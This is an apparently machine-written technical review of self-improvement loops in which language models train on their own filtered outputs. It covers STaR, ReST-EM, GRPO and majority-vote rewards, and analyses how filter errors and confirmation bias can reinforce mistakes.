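# External checks and error reinforcement when language models train on their own outputs

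## How a model trains on its own outputs, and what a filter can get wrong

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on text the model has written. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore yield a different solution, called a sample, each time. Developers draw many samples, filter out the bad ones, and train the model on the rest by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the kept solutions become more probable. They then draw new samples from the updated model and repeat the process.

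The method is attractive because human-written solutions to hard problems are expensive. Few people can write them, and they write them slowly. A model needs only computing time to produce its own solutions, but many of them are wrong, so the quality of the training data depends heavily on the filter.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model must work out what a family spends on a 10-dollar appetizer, four 20-dollar entrees and a 20% tip. In one sample, the model adds the dishes up to 90 dollars and multiplies by 1.2 to get 108. In another, it works out the tip separately and also gets 108. In a third, it leaves out the appetizer and gets 96. A developer with an answer key keeps the two samples that end in 108. Without a key, the developer can keep the same two by majority vote, since 108 came up twice and 96 once. But if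 two of the three samples had left out the appetizer, the developer would have kept the one correct solution by using the key and the two wrong ones by using the vote.

The answer key is an external check, a test that does not depend on the model being trained. Human-written unit tests (small programs that run code and compare the result with the expected one) and proof checkers are also external checks. The vote is an internal signal, a score taken from the model itself.

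### Confirmation bias

Researchers in image classification ran into the trouble with internal signals some years before language models could reason in writing. They were using pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on its own guesses. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one set of experiments, they gave the network the true class of only 500 images out of tens of thousands. The network trained on those 500 for ten passes, then predicted classes for all the other images. It used all of these predictions, unfiltered, as training targets and replaced them with new ones after each pass.

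This naive version misclassified 52.44% of the validation images. A network trained only on the 500 true labels misclassified 43.64% of the test images. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different image sets and slightly different training recipes, but training on the extra images seems to have increased the error rate.

Arazo and colleagues call the cause confirmation bias. The network fits its own incorrect labels and grows more confident in them, and its errors then become harder to correct. In every pass, they computed the network's certainty about the images it got wrong, and this certainty rose steeply during training.

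Two remedies reduced the error when only 500 labels were available. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and the matching blend of their labels, makes a network's predictions less confident, and it cut the error to 32.10%. Guaranteeing that every batch of 100 included 16 images with correct labels from outside the network, where chance would have supplied about one, cut the error to 35.08%. Using both remedies cut it to 13.68%.

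### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the loop to written reasoning. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. They had thousands of questions with known final answers and almost no worked reasoning to go with them, and they wanted a model that would reason on the page before answering. Their model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. One round goes like this:

1. Put a few questions with hand-written reasoning (ten, typically) in front of each training question, so that the model imitates the format, and have it write out reasoning and an answer.
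2. Compare the answer with the key, and keep the reasoning if the answer matches.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the new attempt does end in the correct answer, keep it and delete the hint, so that the training example looks as if the model had got there unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
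5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model as the writer, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Step 3 is called rationalization. Without it the loop stalls, because a question that the model always fails never contributes a training example. In one of the prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the option "grocery cart" is marked CORRECT, and the reasoning leads to that option. In step 4, Zelikman and colleagues start each round again from the original model to avoid overfitting, so a mistake can pass from one round to the next only through the text that the filter keeps.

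On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained without written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% with prompting and 5.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.1%, or 10.7% with rationalization. Because the model solved so few of these problems, few of its answers passed the filter, and the final training set covered only 30.3% of the questions.

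Researchers still compare newer methods against this procedure. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and notes that this kind of accuracy-first training often worsens calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The filter also lets through flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because it tests only the final answer.

### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

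STaR generated one solution per question, taking the most probable token at each step. Rejection sampling instead draws many solutions at random and keeps those that pass the check. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) turned this into an iterative method called ReST-EM. They drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems, checking the mathematics against an answer key and the programs against test cases. They kept at most 10 solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, fine-tuned the base model on those solutions, and repeated the process. They left out rationalization, which in their preliminary trials led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

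The "EM" is expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. One step weights the current model's samples by their reward. The other refits the model to the weighted samples by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $p_\theta$ the model, and $r$ is 1 for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is plain fine-tuning on the solutions that passed.

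Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop adds anything that a bigger first batch would not. On the mathematics problems, PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used, reached 40.3% accuracy after one round with three times as many solutions per problem and 41.9% after three ordinary rounds, so repetition helped slightly. On the programming problems, a second round made test performance worse, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

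Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) runs the same loop in much smaller steps. An automatic check scores each solution, training immediately adjusts the model using the scores, and the adjusted model generates the next batch, so there are no separate stages of collecting a dataset and fine-tuning on it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series among the models whose makers scaled up RLVR.

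The most common recipe in open projects is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It draws a group of $G$ solutions to one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and turns the rewards into "advantages":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose 2 of 8 solutions pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To keep the steps small, the method caps how much the objective can gain from a change in any one token's probability, and it usually also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

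Rejection sampling discards rejected solutions, so when the filter wrongly rejects a correct solution, the only loss is a wasted sample. In GRPO, the same mistake makes the correct solution less probable. The two methods treat accepted solutions alike. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong solutions.

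### Filters that need no answer key

All the procedures so far assume that somebody knows the answers or has written the tests. For language models, the oldest substitute is voting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a way to answer questions by sampling several lines of reasoning and returning the most common answer. The paper's conclusion suggested that the winning answers could serve as training data.

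Huang and colleagues trained a model of 540 billion parameters on its own outputs. They drew 32 lines of reasoning per question, kept every one that ended in the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. In support of the method, they showed that the most common answer is more likely to be right when a larger share of samples agree on it. When the most common answer is wrong, it tends to have fewer samples behind it and so contributes fewer training examples. This argument is good when wrong answers vary, but it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this possibility for complex problems, where the most common answer may reflect a systematic bias.

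Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. If $\hat a$ is the most common final answer among the samples for a problem, then

$$r(y) = 1 \ \text{if the answer in } y \text{ equals } \hat a, \qquad r(y) = 0 \ \text{otherwise}.$$

They drew 64 samples for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. The method is called "test-time reinforcement learning" because it trains directly on test questions, without labels. Later work tends to keep the majority-vote reward and change other parts of the method. *SelectTTRL* (2026), for instance, changes only the choice of questions. The "majority" answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.

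Confidence rewards go further and do without a final answer altogether. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward what they call self-certainty. At each position in a solution, the model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Self-certainty measures how far that spread lies from a perfectly even one, and averages over the length $|o|$ of the solution:

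$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{<i}$ the solution up to that point, $U$ the even distribution, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The score is zero when the model's distribution is even and high when it is concentrated. This score replaces $r_i$ in the GRPO formula. He and colleagues list several related scores, such as the probability of the whole solution or the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens.

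The justification for this reward is that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and that confidence often correlates with correctness. But the reward sets no minimum score, and GRPO compares the solutions in a group only with one another. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one solution scores above average and the update reinforces it, even when every solution in the group is wrong.

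In self-judging, the model reads a finished solution and gives it a verdict or a score, which becomes the reward. The hope is that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and for that reason He et al. group this kind of self-verification with external methods. However, the verdict still comes from the model being trained, so it counts as an internal signal, and a misconception that led to an error in the solution may well lead to an error in the verdict.

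### Counting the errors

A filter can accept a wrong solution, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, so in what follows, "wrong" means that the final answer is wrong.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the filter accepts. The false-discovery rate is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Several papers call the false-discovery rate the "false positive rate", but the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. The false-discovery rate describes the training set, so it depends on how good the model is as well as on the filter.

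Both columns show 1,000 samples passed through a filter that accepts 2% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones. Only the share of correct samples going in differs.

| | 40% of samples correct | 5% of samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong samples | 600 | 950 |
| Correct samples kept | 360 | 45 |
| Wrong samples kept | 12 | 19 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
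| False-discovery rate | 3.2% (12 of 372) | 30% (19 of 64) |

The same filter yields a nearly clean training set in one case and a badly contaminated one in the other. In general, if $p$ is the share of correct samples, $\rho^+$ the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the share of correct solutions that the filter rejects, then

$$\text{false-discovery rate} = \frac{(1-p)\,\rho^+}{(1-p)\,\rho^+ + p\,(1-\rho^-)}.$$

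With the figures above, most of the kept samples are wrong once fewer than about 2.2% of all samples are correct. To teach a model something new, developers have to train it on problems it rarely solves, and a filter that looks good performs worst on those problems. A cap on solutions per problem, like the limit of 10 in ReST-EM, should make the overall mix somewhat worse, because it mainly discards solutions to easy problems, where nearly everything kept is right. If training raises the share of correct samples, the false-discovery rate falls without any change to the filter, provided the filter still accepts only 2% of wrong samples.

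The vote errs differently because it accepts only one answer per problem. If the most common answer is right, the vote accepts every sample with that answer and rejects the rest. If the most common answer is wrong, the vote accepts only wrong solutions and rejects every correct one. The false-discovery rate for a single problem is therefore either 0% or 100%.

An average over all rewards can hide this. Zuo and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. At the start of training, the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer accounting for 16.6% of samples. When the vote picked a wrong answer, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call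 this a "lucky hit" and offer it as a reason the method works despite bad labels.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct even when every accepted solution is wrong. Suppose 11 of 64 samples share one wrong answer and the other 53 are wrong in different ways. Then 53 of the 64 rewards (83%) are correct and the false-positive rate is only 17%, but all 11 accepted solutions are wrong. GRPO advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all 64 samples enter the update, it pushes each of those 11 up nearly five times as hard as it pushes any other sample down.

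The next vote starts from a model that favours the mistake more strongly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer receives the reward and its share of the vote grows with each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. The image classifiers showed the same confirmation bias, but with a single guess instead of a vote.

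An answer key cannot drift in this way, because it stays the same whatever the model writes, but it can still pass wrong solutions. If the 12 wrong solutions among the 372 have nothing in common, the 360 good ones probably outweigh them. But if they share a feature that gets past the check every time, a model that trains on them will produce more solutions like them in the next round. Judging an external check, like judging a vote, therefore requires knowing both how many errors pass and what effect repeated training on them has.

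## Theory of loops in which the model judges itself

When a model's own vote determines which solutions are rewarded, a common mistake can become more common with every round. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In one account, which tracks a single problem through training, the vote locks in whichever answer was most common at the start. In the other, which adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems, the effects of wrong votes largely cancel out.

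### One problem at a time

He and colleagues begin with the quantity that reinforcement learning commonly maximizes, the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, and $\beta$ is the price of drift. The higher $\beta$ is, the less the model moves for a given reward. The trade-off has an exact solution: multiply the probability of every solution by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The majority-vote reward $r$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so one full update turns that answer's total probability $p$ into

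$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, so the multiplier is about 2.72. The model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
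| 3 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The wrong answer started with a lead of ten percentage points and now has a probability of 0.93. With $\beta = 10$, the first update would have raised its probability only to 0.42, and with $\beta = 0.1$, to above 0.999. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if the correct answer had started at 0.40, it would also have climbed to 0.93.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the vote picks the same answer in every round and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer, and the solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions. The convergence is geometric. If every update reaches the exact solution, the probability left for all other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, which is about 0.37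 for $\beta = 1$. Partial updates slow the convergence but don't change the limit.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. It is plausible when the vote has many samples, because the leading answer keeps extending its lead, but a vote among eight samples can go to a different answer by chance. The proof also assumes that the reference copy is updated each round, so the penalty applies only to drift from the previous round's model. Penalizing drift from the original model instead would stop the growth. In the example, the exact solution would stay at 0.64 no matter how many rounds followed.

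To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples. Their share rose at each of the first ten steps and was at least 98.5% after 50, and the leading answer never changed. In a second experiment, they trained on 25 problems, again one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of the vote. After 100 passes, the model's top answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

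Many training runs leave out the drift penalty altogether, which sets $\beta$ to zero and makes the formula useless. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, work out what happens then under GRPO. They lump all wrong answers together and follow the probability $p$ of the correct one. When each vote has three samples, their equation reduces to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1),$$

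where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so one half is a tipping point. A model that is right 60% of the time on a problem drifts towards always being right, and a model that is right 40% of the time drifts at the same speed towards never being right. Real wrong answers are usually more scattered than this, which lowers the tipping point, since the correct answer then needs only to beat each rival separately.

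Drawing more samples doesn't help a model on the wrong side of the tipping point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the errors of a vote into two parts. One is bad luck in sampling, when the vote misses the answer that the model really gives most often. The other is bias, when the answer that the model gives most often is wrong. For a problem with two possible answers and $m$ samples, they bound the probability of bad luck by

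$$\exp\!\big(-2m\,|q - \tfrac{1}{2}|^2\big),$$

where $q$ is the model's probability of being right. If $q$ is 0.4 and the vote has 501 samples, the bound is about 1 in 22,000. But here the "bad luck" would be the vote landing on the correct answer. A larger vote picks the wrong answer more reliably, and its near-unanimity makes the answer look trustworthy. Wang and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can detect this bias without outside supervision.

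A second model can provide labels that depend less on the model being trained. Yang and colleagues train two models side by side and reward each for agreeing with the other's vote. When only one model gets a problem right, this moves the wrong model towards the correct answer, but it also moves the correct model towards the wrong one. The method helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Before training, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family.

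### When a model can judge its own work

In the one-problem account, everything depends on whether the model is already right where it is confident. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn a version of this condition into something measurable. They have a model generate solutions, have it judge them, and compare the accuracy of the solutions before and after it discards the ones it judges bad. The difference is the generation-verification gap:

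$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J\big(f[w]\big) - J(f).$$

$J(f)$ is the average accuracy of model $f$, and $f[w]$ is the same model with its outputs reweighted by its own verdicts. The gap is $J(f[w]) - J(f)$. Suppose 40 of 100 samples are correct, and the model accepts 30 of those 40 and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. The accepted samples are then 60% correct, so the gap is 20 percentage points. On a single problem, the gap is positive whenever the model accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones, as it does here (75% against 33%). A vote that picks a wrong answer accepts no correct solutions, so its gap on that problem is negative. The average gap over many problems can still be positive, so a vote can improve a model overall while making it worse on particular problems.

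Song and colleagues measured the gap in models trained only to predict text. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no positive gaps, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better, and the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with training compute when the researchers used the more stable ways of asking for a verdict. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model it judged, because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

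They also found tasks where the gap nearly vanished. On 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, but no gap reached one percentage point. A model that can't answer a factual question usually can't judge an answer to it either. Checking a finished four-by-four Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, but only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models benefited from this. Filtering raised its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, while the gaps of the smaller models stayed near zero.

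The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. When Song and colleagues ran the loop on grade-school word problems with four Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct, rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The model was getting more reliable on problems it could already solve and losing rare correct answers on the others, which fits the decline of the correct answer in the table above. Fine-tuning also taught two of the models to write their answers in the required format, so their accuracy rose more in the first round than the gap allowed.

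Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that although a model can't gain information by talking to itself, it may improve by using knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. A model can easily compute how probable a finished solution is, but finding the most probable solution is computationally hard. Training can do this search once and store the result. They call this sharpening, and define it for a reward equal to the log-probability of a solution under the original model. A model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of problems, it gives a total probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the original model's most probable solution or solutions.

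How many samples this takes depends on what they call coverage,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable solution to problem $x$ under the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If that solution has a probability of one in a thousand, a developer needs on the order of a thousand samples to see it once. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any method that relies on sampling from the original model and scoring the samples must grow with this number. Picking the most probable sample and fine-tuning on it comes close to the best possible cost. They also describe a reinforcement learning method that explores deliberately and can avoid the dependence on coverage, under extra assumptions about the model.

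Whether the most probable solution is correct is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle, but the evidence is mostly favourable. Across several models and tasks, correct solutions tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of 50 samples always beat a single random sample, but not always greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. For some weak models, probability was a poor guide to correctness, and in other cases picking the most probable solution favoured short ones that left out useful reasoning. In the training experiments, Huang, Block and colleagues improved the accuracy of the small model Phi3.5-Mini by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on grade-school word problems, where probability tracked correctness less closely.

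### Adding up the whole batch

If training on the majority vote only made a model more likely to give its initial majority answer to each problem, its single-sample accuracy could at best reach the accuracy of its initial vote. In the original experiments with the majority-vote reward, Zuo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the accuracy of its initial 64-sample vote with its average single-sample accuracy after training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The accuracy of its vote also rose, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Better formatting may explain some of these gains, but probably not all of them.

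Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the one-problem account uses the wrong unit of analysis. Training converts the rewards for each problem into a gradient, a list of small adjustments with one entry for every parameter. It then adds up the gradients of all the problems in a batch and applies the sum to the parameters they share. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong votes matter mainly when many of them push the shared parameters in the same direction.

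To separate the harmless part of the error from the harmful part, Wilson and colleagues compare the vote's update with the gold update, which is the sum that an answer key would have produced from the same samples:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the part of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. (The paper's symbol for it is $\beta$, which is unrelated to the drift penalty.) The remainder $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which is perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage slows learning, much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection moves the model in a different direction.

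Misdirection cancels for the same reason that a random walk makes slow progress. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction end a hundred steps away. The gold gradients of different problems have a common component, presumably because similar skills help with many problems, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the size of a large batch. Errors with no common direction grow only with its square root. Wilson and colleagues derive the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, $R$, from four things: the share $\varepsilon$ of problems with a wrong vote, the number $B$ of problems in the batch, the typical sizes $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_g$ of an error and of a gold gradient, and the average alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ between the errors of different problems and between their gold gradients:

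$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Suppose that half the votes are wrong, that errors and gold gradients are equally large, and that $\rho_g$ is 0.022, close to the measured value. If the errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ is 0.27 with 256 problems in the batch and 0.03 with 25,600. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the gold gradients are ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), $R$ never falls below 0.5 at any batch size.

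The result that unrelated errors cancel "at any rate" concerns only the direction of the update. A high error rate can still shrink the update to nothing. For an answer key with randomly flipped labels, Wilson and colleagues show that the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gold update, where $\varepsilon$ is now the probability of a flip. Thus 40% of the gold update survives when 30% of the labels are flipped, and none survives when half are flipped.

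### Gradients on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the gradient of every sampled solution and reweighted these gradients according to different rewards. They compared the resulting updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

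Two gold updates from different halves of the problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each problem's gradient is specific to that problem. On most of the models, the vote's update matched a gold update from the other half about as well. When corrected for the noise from the choice of problems, the estimated cosine between the expected vote and gold updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models (sampling error can push it above 1). The 95% intervals all included 1, but the widest ran from about 0.92 to 1.07, so small differences remain possible.

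The most informative comparison used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and two deliberately corrupted versions of an answer key. One version flipped labels at random. The other flipped about as many by a consistent rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect solutions right.

| Labels flipped | Cosine with gold, random flips | Cosine with gold, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
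| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards at random left the direction intact, although the result at 30% was too noisy for a reliable interval. Flipping the same number according to solution length nearly destroyed the direction at 20% and reversed it at 30%. The vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the solutions, but its errors were about as unrelated to each other as random rewards are, and its cosine was 0.997.

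Rewards that favour the same kind of solution on every problem fell slightly short. Self-certainty scored 0.97 after a correction for length and 0.90 without it, and a separately trained reward model scored 0.98. Rewarding length alone scored −0.42. The damage depends on the size of the errors relative to the useful signal as well as on how aligned the errors are with one another, as the formula for $R$ implies. The reward model's errors were more aligned than those of the 20% length rule, yet the reward model stayed close to the gold direction.

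The main comparison leaves out some of the hardest problems. If all of a problem's samples are wrong, the gold gradient is zero, but the vote still rewards the most common mistake. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the main figures use only the 164 of 256 problems that had both right and wrong samples. When Wilson and colleagues put the others back, the corrected cosine changed little, from 0.999 to 0.985, but the misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the gold update. The errors these problems add may be unrelated to each other.

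### Training runs of 20 steps

An update that improves the model at one point in training doesn't guarantee a good final model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base from the same starting point either with gold rewards or with votes, using the same 256 problems at each step and no drift penalty. After 20 steps, they drew 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem and checked how often the most common answer was right. This majority accuracy had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold rewards.

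Training on votes looks better when measured by single-sample accuracy, which rose by 0.237 with votes and by 0.262 with gold rewards. Much of this gain looks like the sharpening described in the one-problem account, with single samples moving towards an answer that was already the most common. But of 66 difficult problems on which the original model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples. Three of 68 correct majorities became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from updates computed on others.

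It is unclear why gold rewards finished ahead. At step 20 the vote's update still had a corrected cosine of 1.00 with the gold update, and doubling the batch did not clearly close an earlier gap in majority accuracy. One clue is that errors in the vote's update were slightly related across steps. Over nine steps, their average cosine with one another was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards, and they accumulated slightly faster than the random walk expected of unrelated errors. In the run trained on votes, the gap between the vote's reward and true accuracy also widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while it hardly changed in the gold run. These effects are small, but they are in the direction that confirmation bias would produce.

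One way to break the feedback is to have the frozen original model do all the voting, so that errors learned during training can't influence later labels. Wilson and colleagues tried this on the samples from step 20. The frozen model's majority vote was right on 33% of the problems, close to the current model's 35%, but its labels delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels.

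These runs are weak evidence about longer training. They cover one Qwen model, with two runs per reward, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. After step 15, the randomness of the vote-trained model's output rose sharply, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed. They also compared raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales the gradient for each parameter, which can change the direction of the update. In He and colleagues' much longer runs, even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

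### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts contradict each other less than they first appear to. He and colleagues tested their theorem by training on one problem at a time, which removes the influence of other problems that the batch account relies on. Their result shows why repeated voting, on its own, reinforces confident mistakes and eliminates rare correct answers, but it doesn't explain how training on some problems can correct the answers to others.

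He and colleagues observed such corrections themselves. They trained separately on each of six problems where the model's most confident sample was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. This was an easy test because the model's confident samples on those two problems had usually been correct when it trained on them directly. Training on the six may only have made the model more decisive in general. In a harder test, they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved. The batch account makes this result less surprising if the 32 mistakes had little in common.

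That account does not yet explain why long runs fail. They may fail because errors that start out unrelated become shared. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem. The push towards "0" would be the same on every problem, so averaging over a batch would not cancel it. Once every sample agreed, all the GRPO advantages would be zero and the reward would not move the model away from "0".

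One could test this by measuring how aligned the errors are throughout a long run, including after it collapses. The batch account would also explain the collapse if the errors became aligned before accuracy fell, but the hardening of individual answers would be the better explanation if they stayed unrelated while it fell. Training repeatedly on the same problems is another test. Wilson and colleagues expect this to make errors accumulate, but He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps on a single set of 32 problems.

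A more direct experiment would hold the number of wrong votes fixed and change only how the mistakes are related. One copy of a model would train on problems where its majority answers all come from one misconception, such as treating dependent events as independent. Another copy would train on the same number of unrelated mistakes, made with the same confidence. If the one-problem account is right, both copies should become more confident in their wrong answers to the training problems by about the same amount. If the batch account is right, the first copy should do much worse than the second on new problems, because only its errors push the shared parameters in a consistent direction.

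## Theory of loops with an outside but imperfect checker

An outside checker doesn't change with the model, as a majority vote does, but it still accepts some wrong solutions, and the loop trains on them. Over many rounds, these errors can die out, persist or become dominant, depending mainly on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can reproduce.

### When a filter prevents model collapse

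Models that train on the output of other models often get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be to prevent it. Their theory covers a linear classifier, which separates two overlapping clouds of points with a flat boundary. A generator labels the points and gets a share $p$ of the labels wrong. A checker keeps each correctly labelled point with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$, and a new classifier trains on the points that remain. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on a breakdown point:

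$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

The new classifier agrees with the best possible one on every point if $p$ is below $p_\star$ and gives the opposite answer on every point if $p$ is above $p_\star$.

The condition $p < p_\star$ holds exactly when more than half of the kept labels are correct. Without a filter, $p_\star$ is 0.5. For a filter with the error rates used earlier (2% of wrong labels accepted, 10% of correct ones rejected), it is about 0.978. The classifier tolerates so many wrong labels because it is too simple to memorize individual ones, so with enough data the correct majority determines the boundary. A correct majority is a much weaker guarantee for a language model, which can learn to reproduce a minority of wrong solutions.

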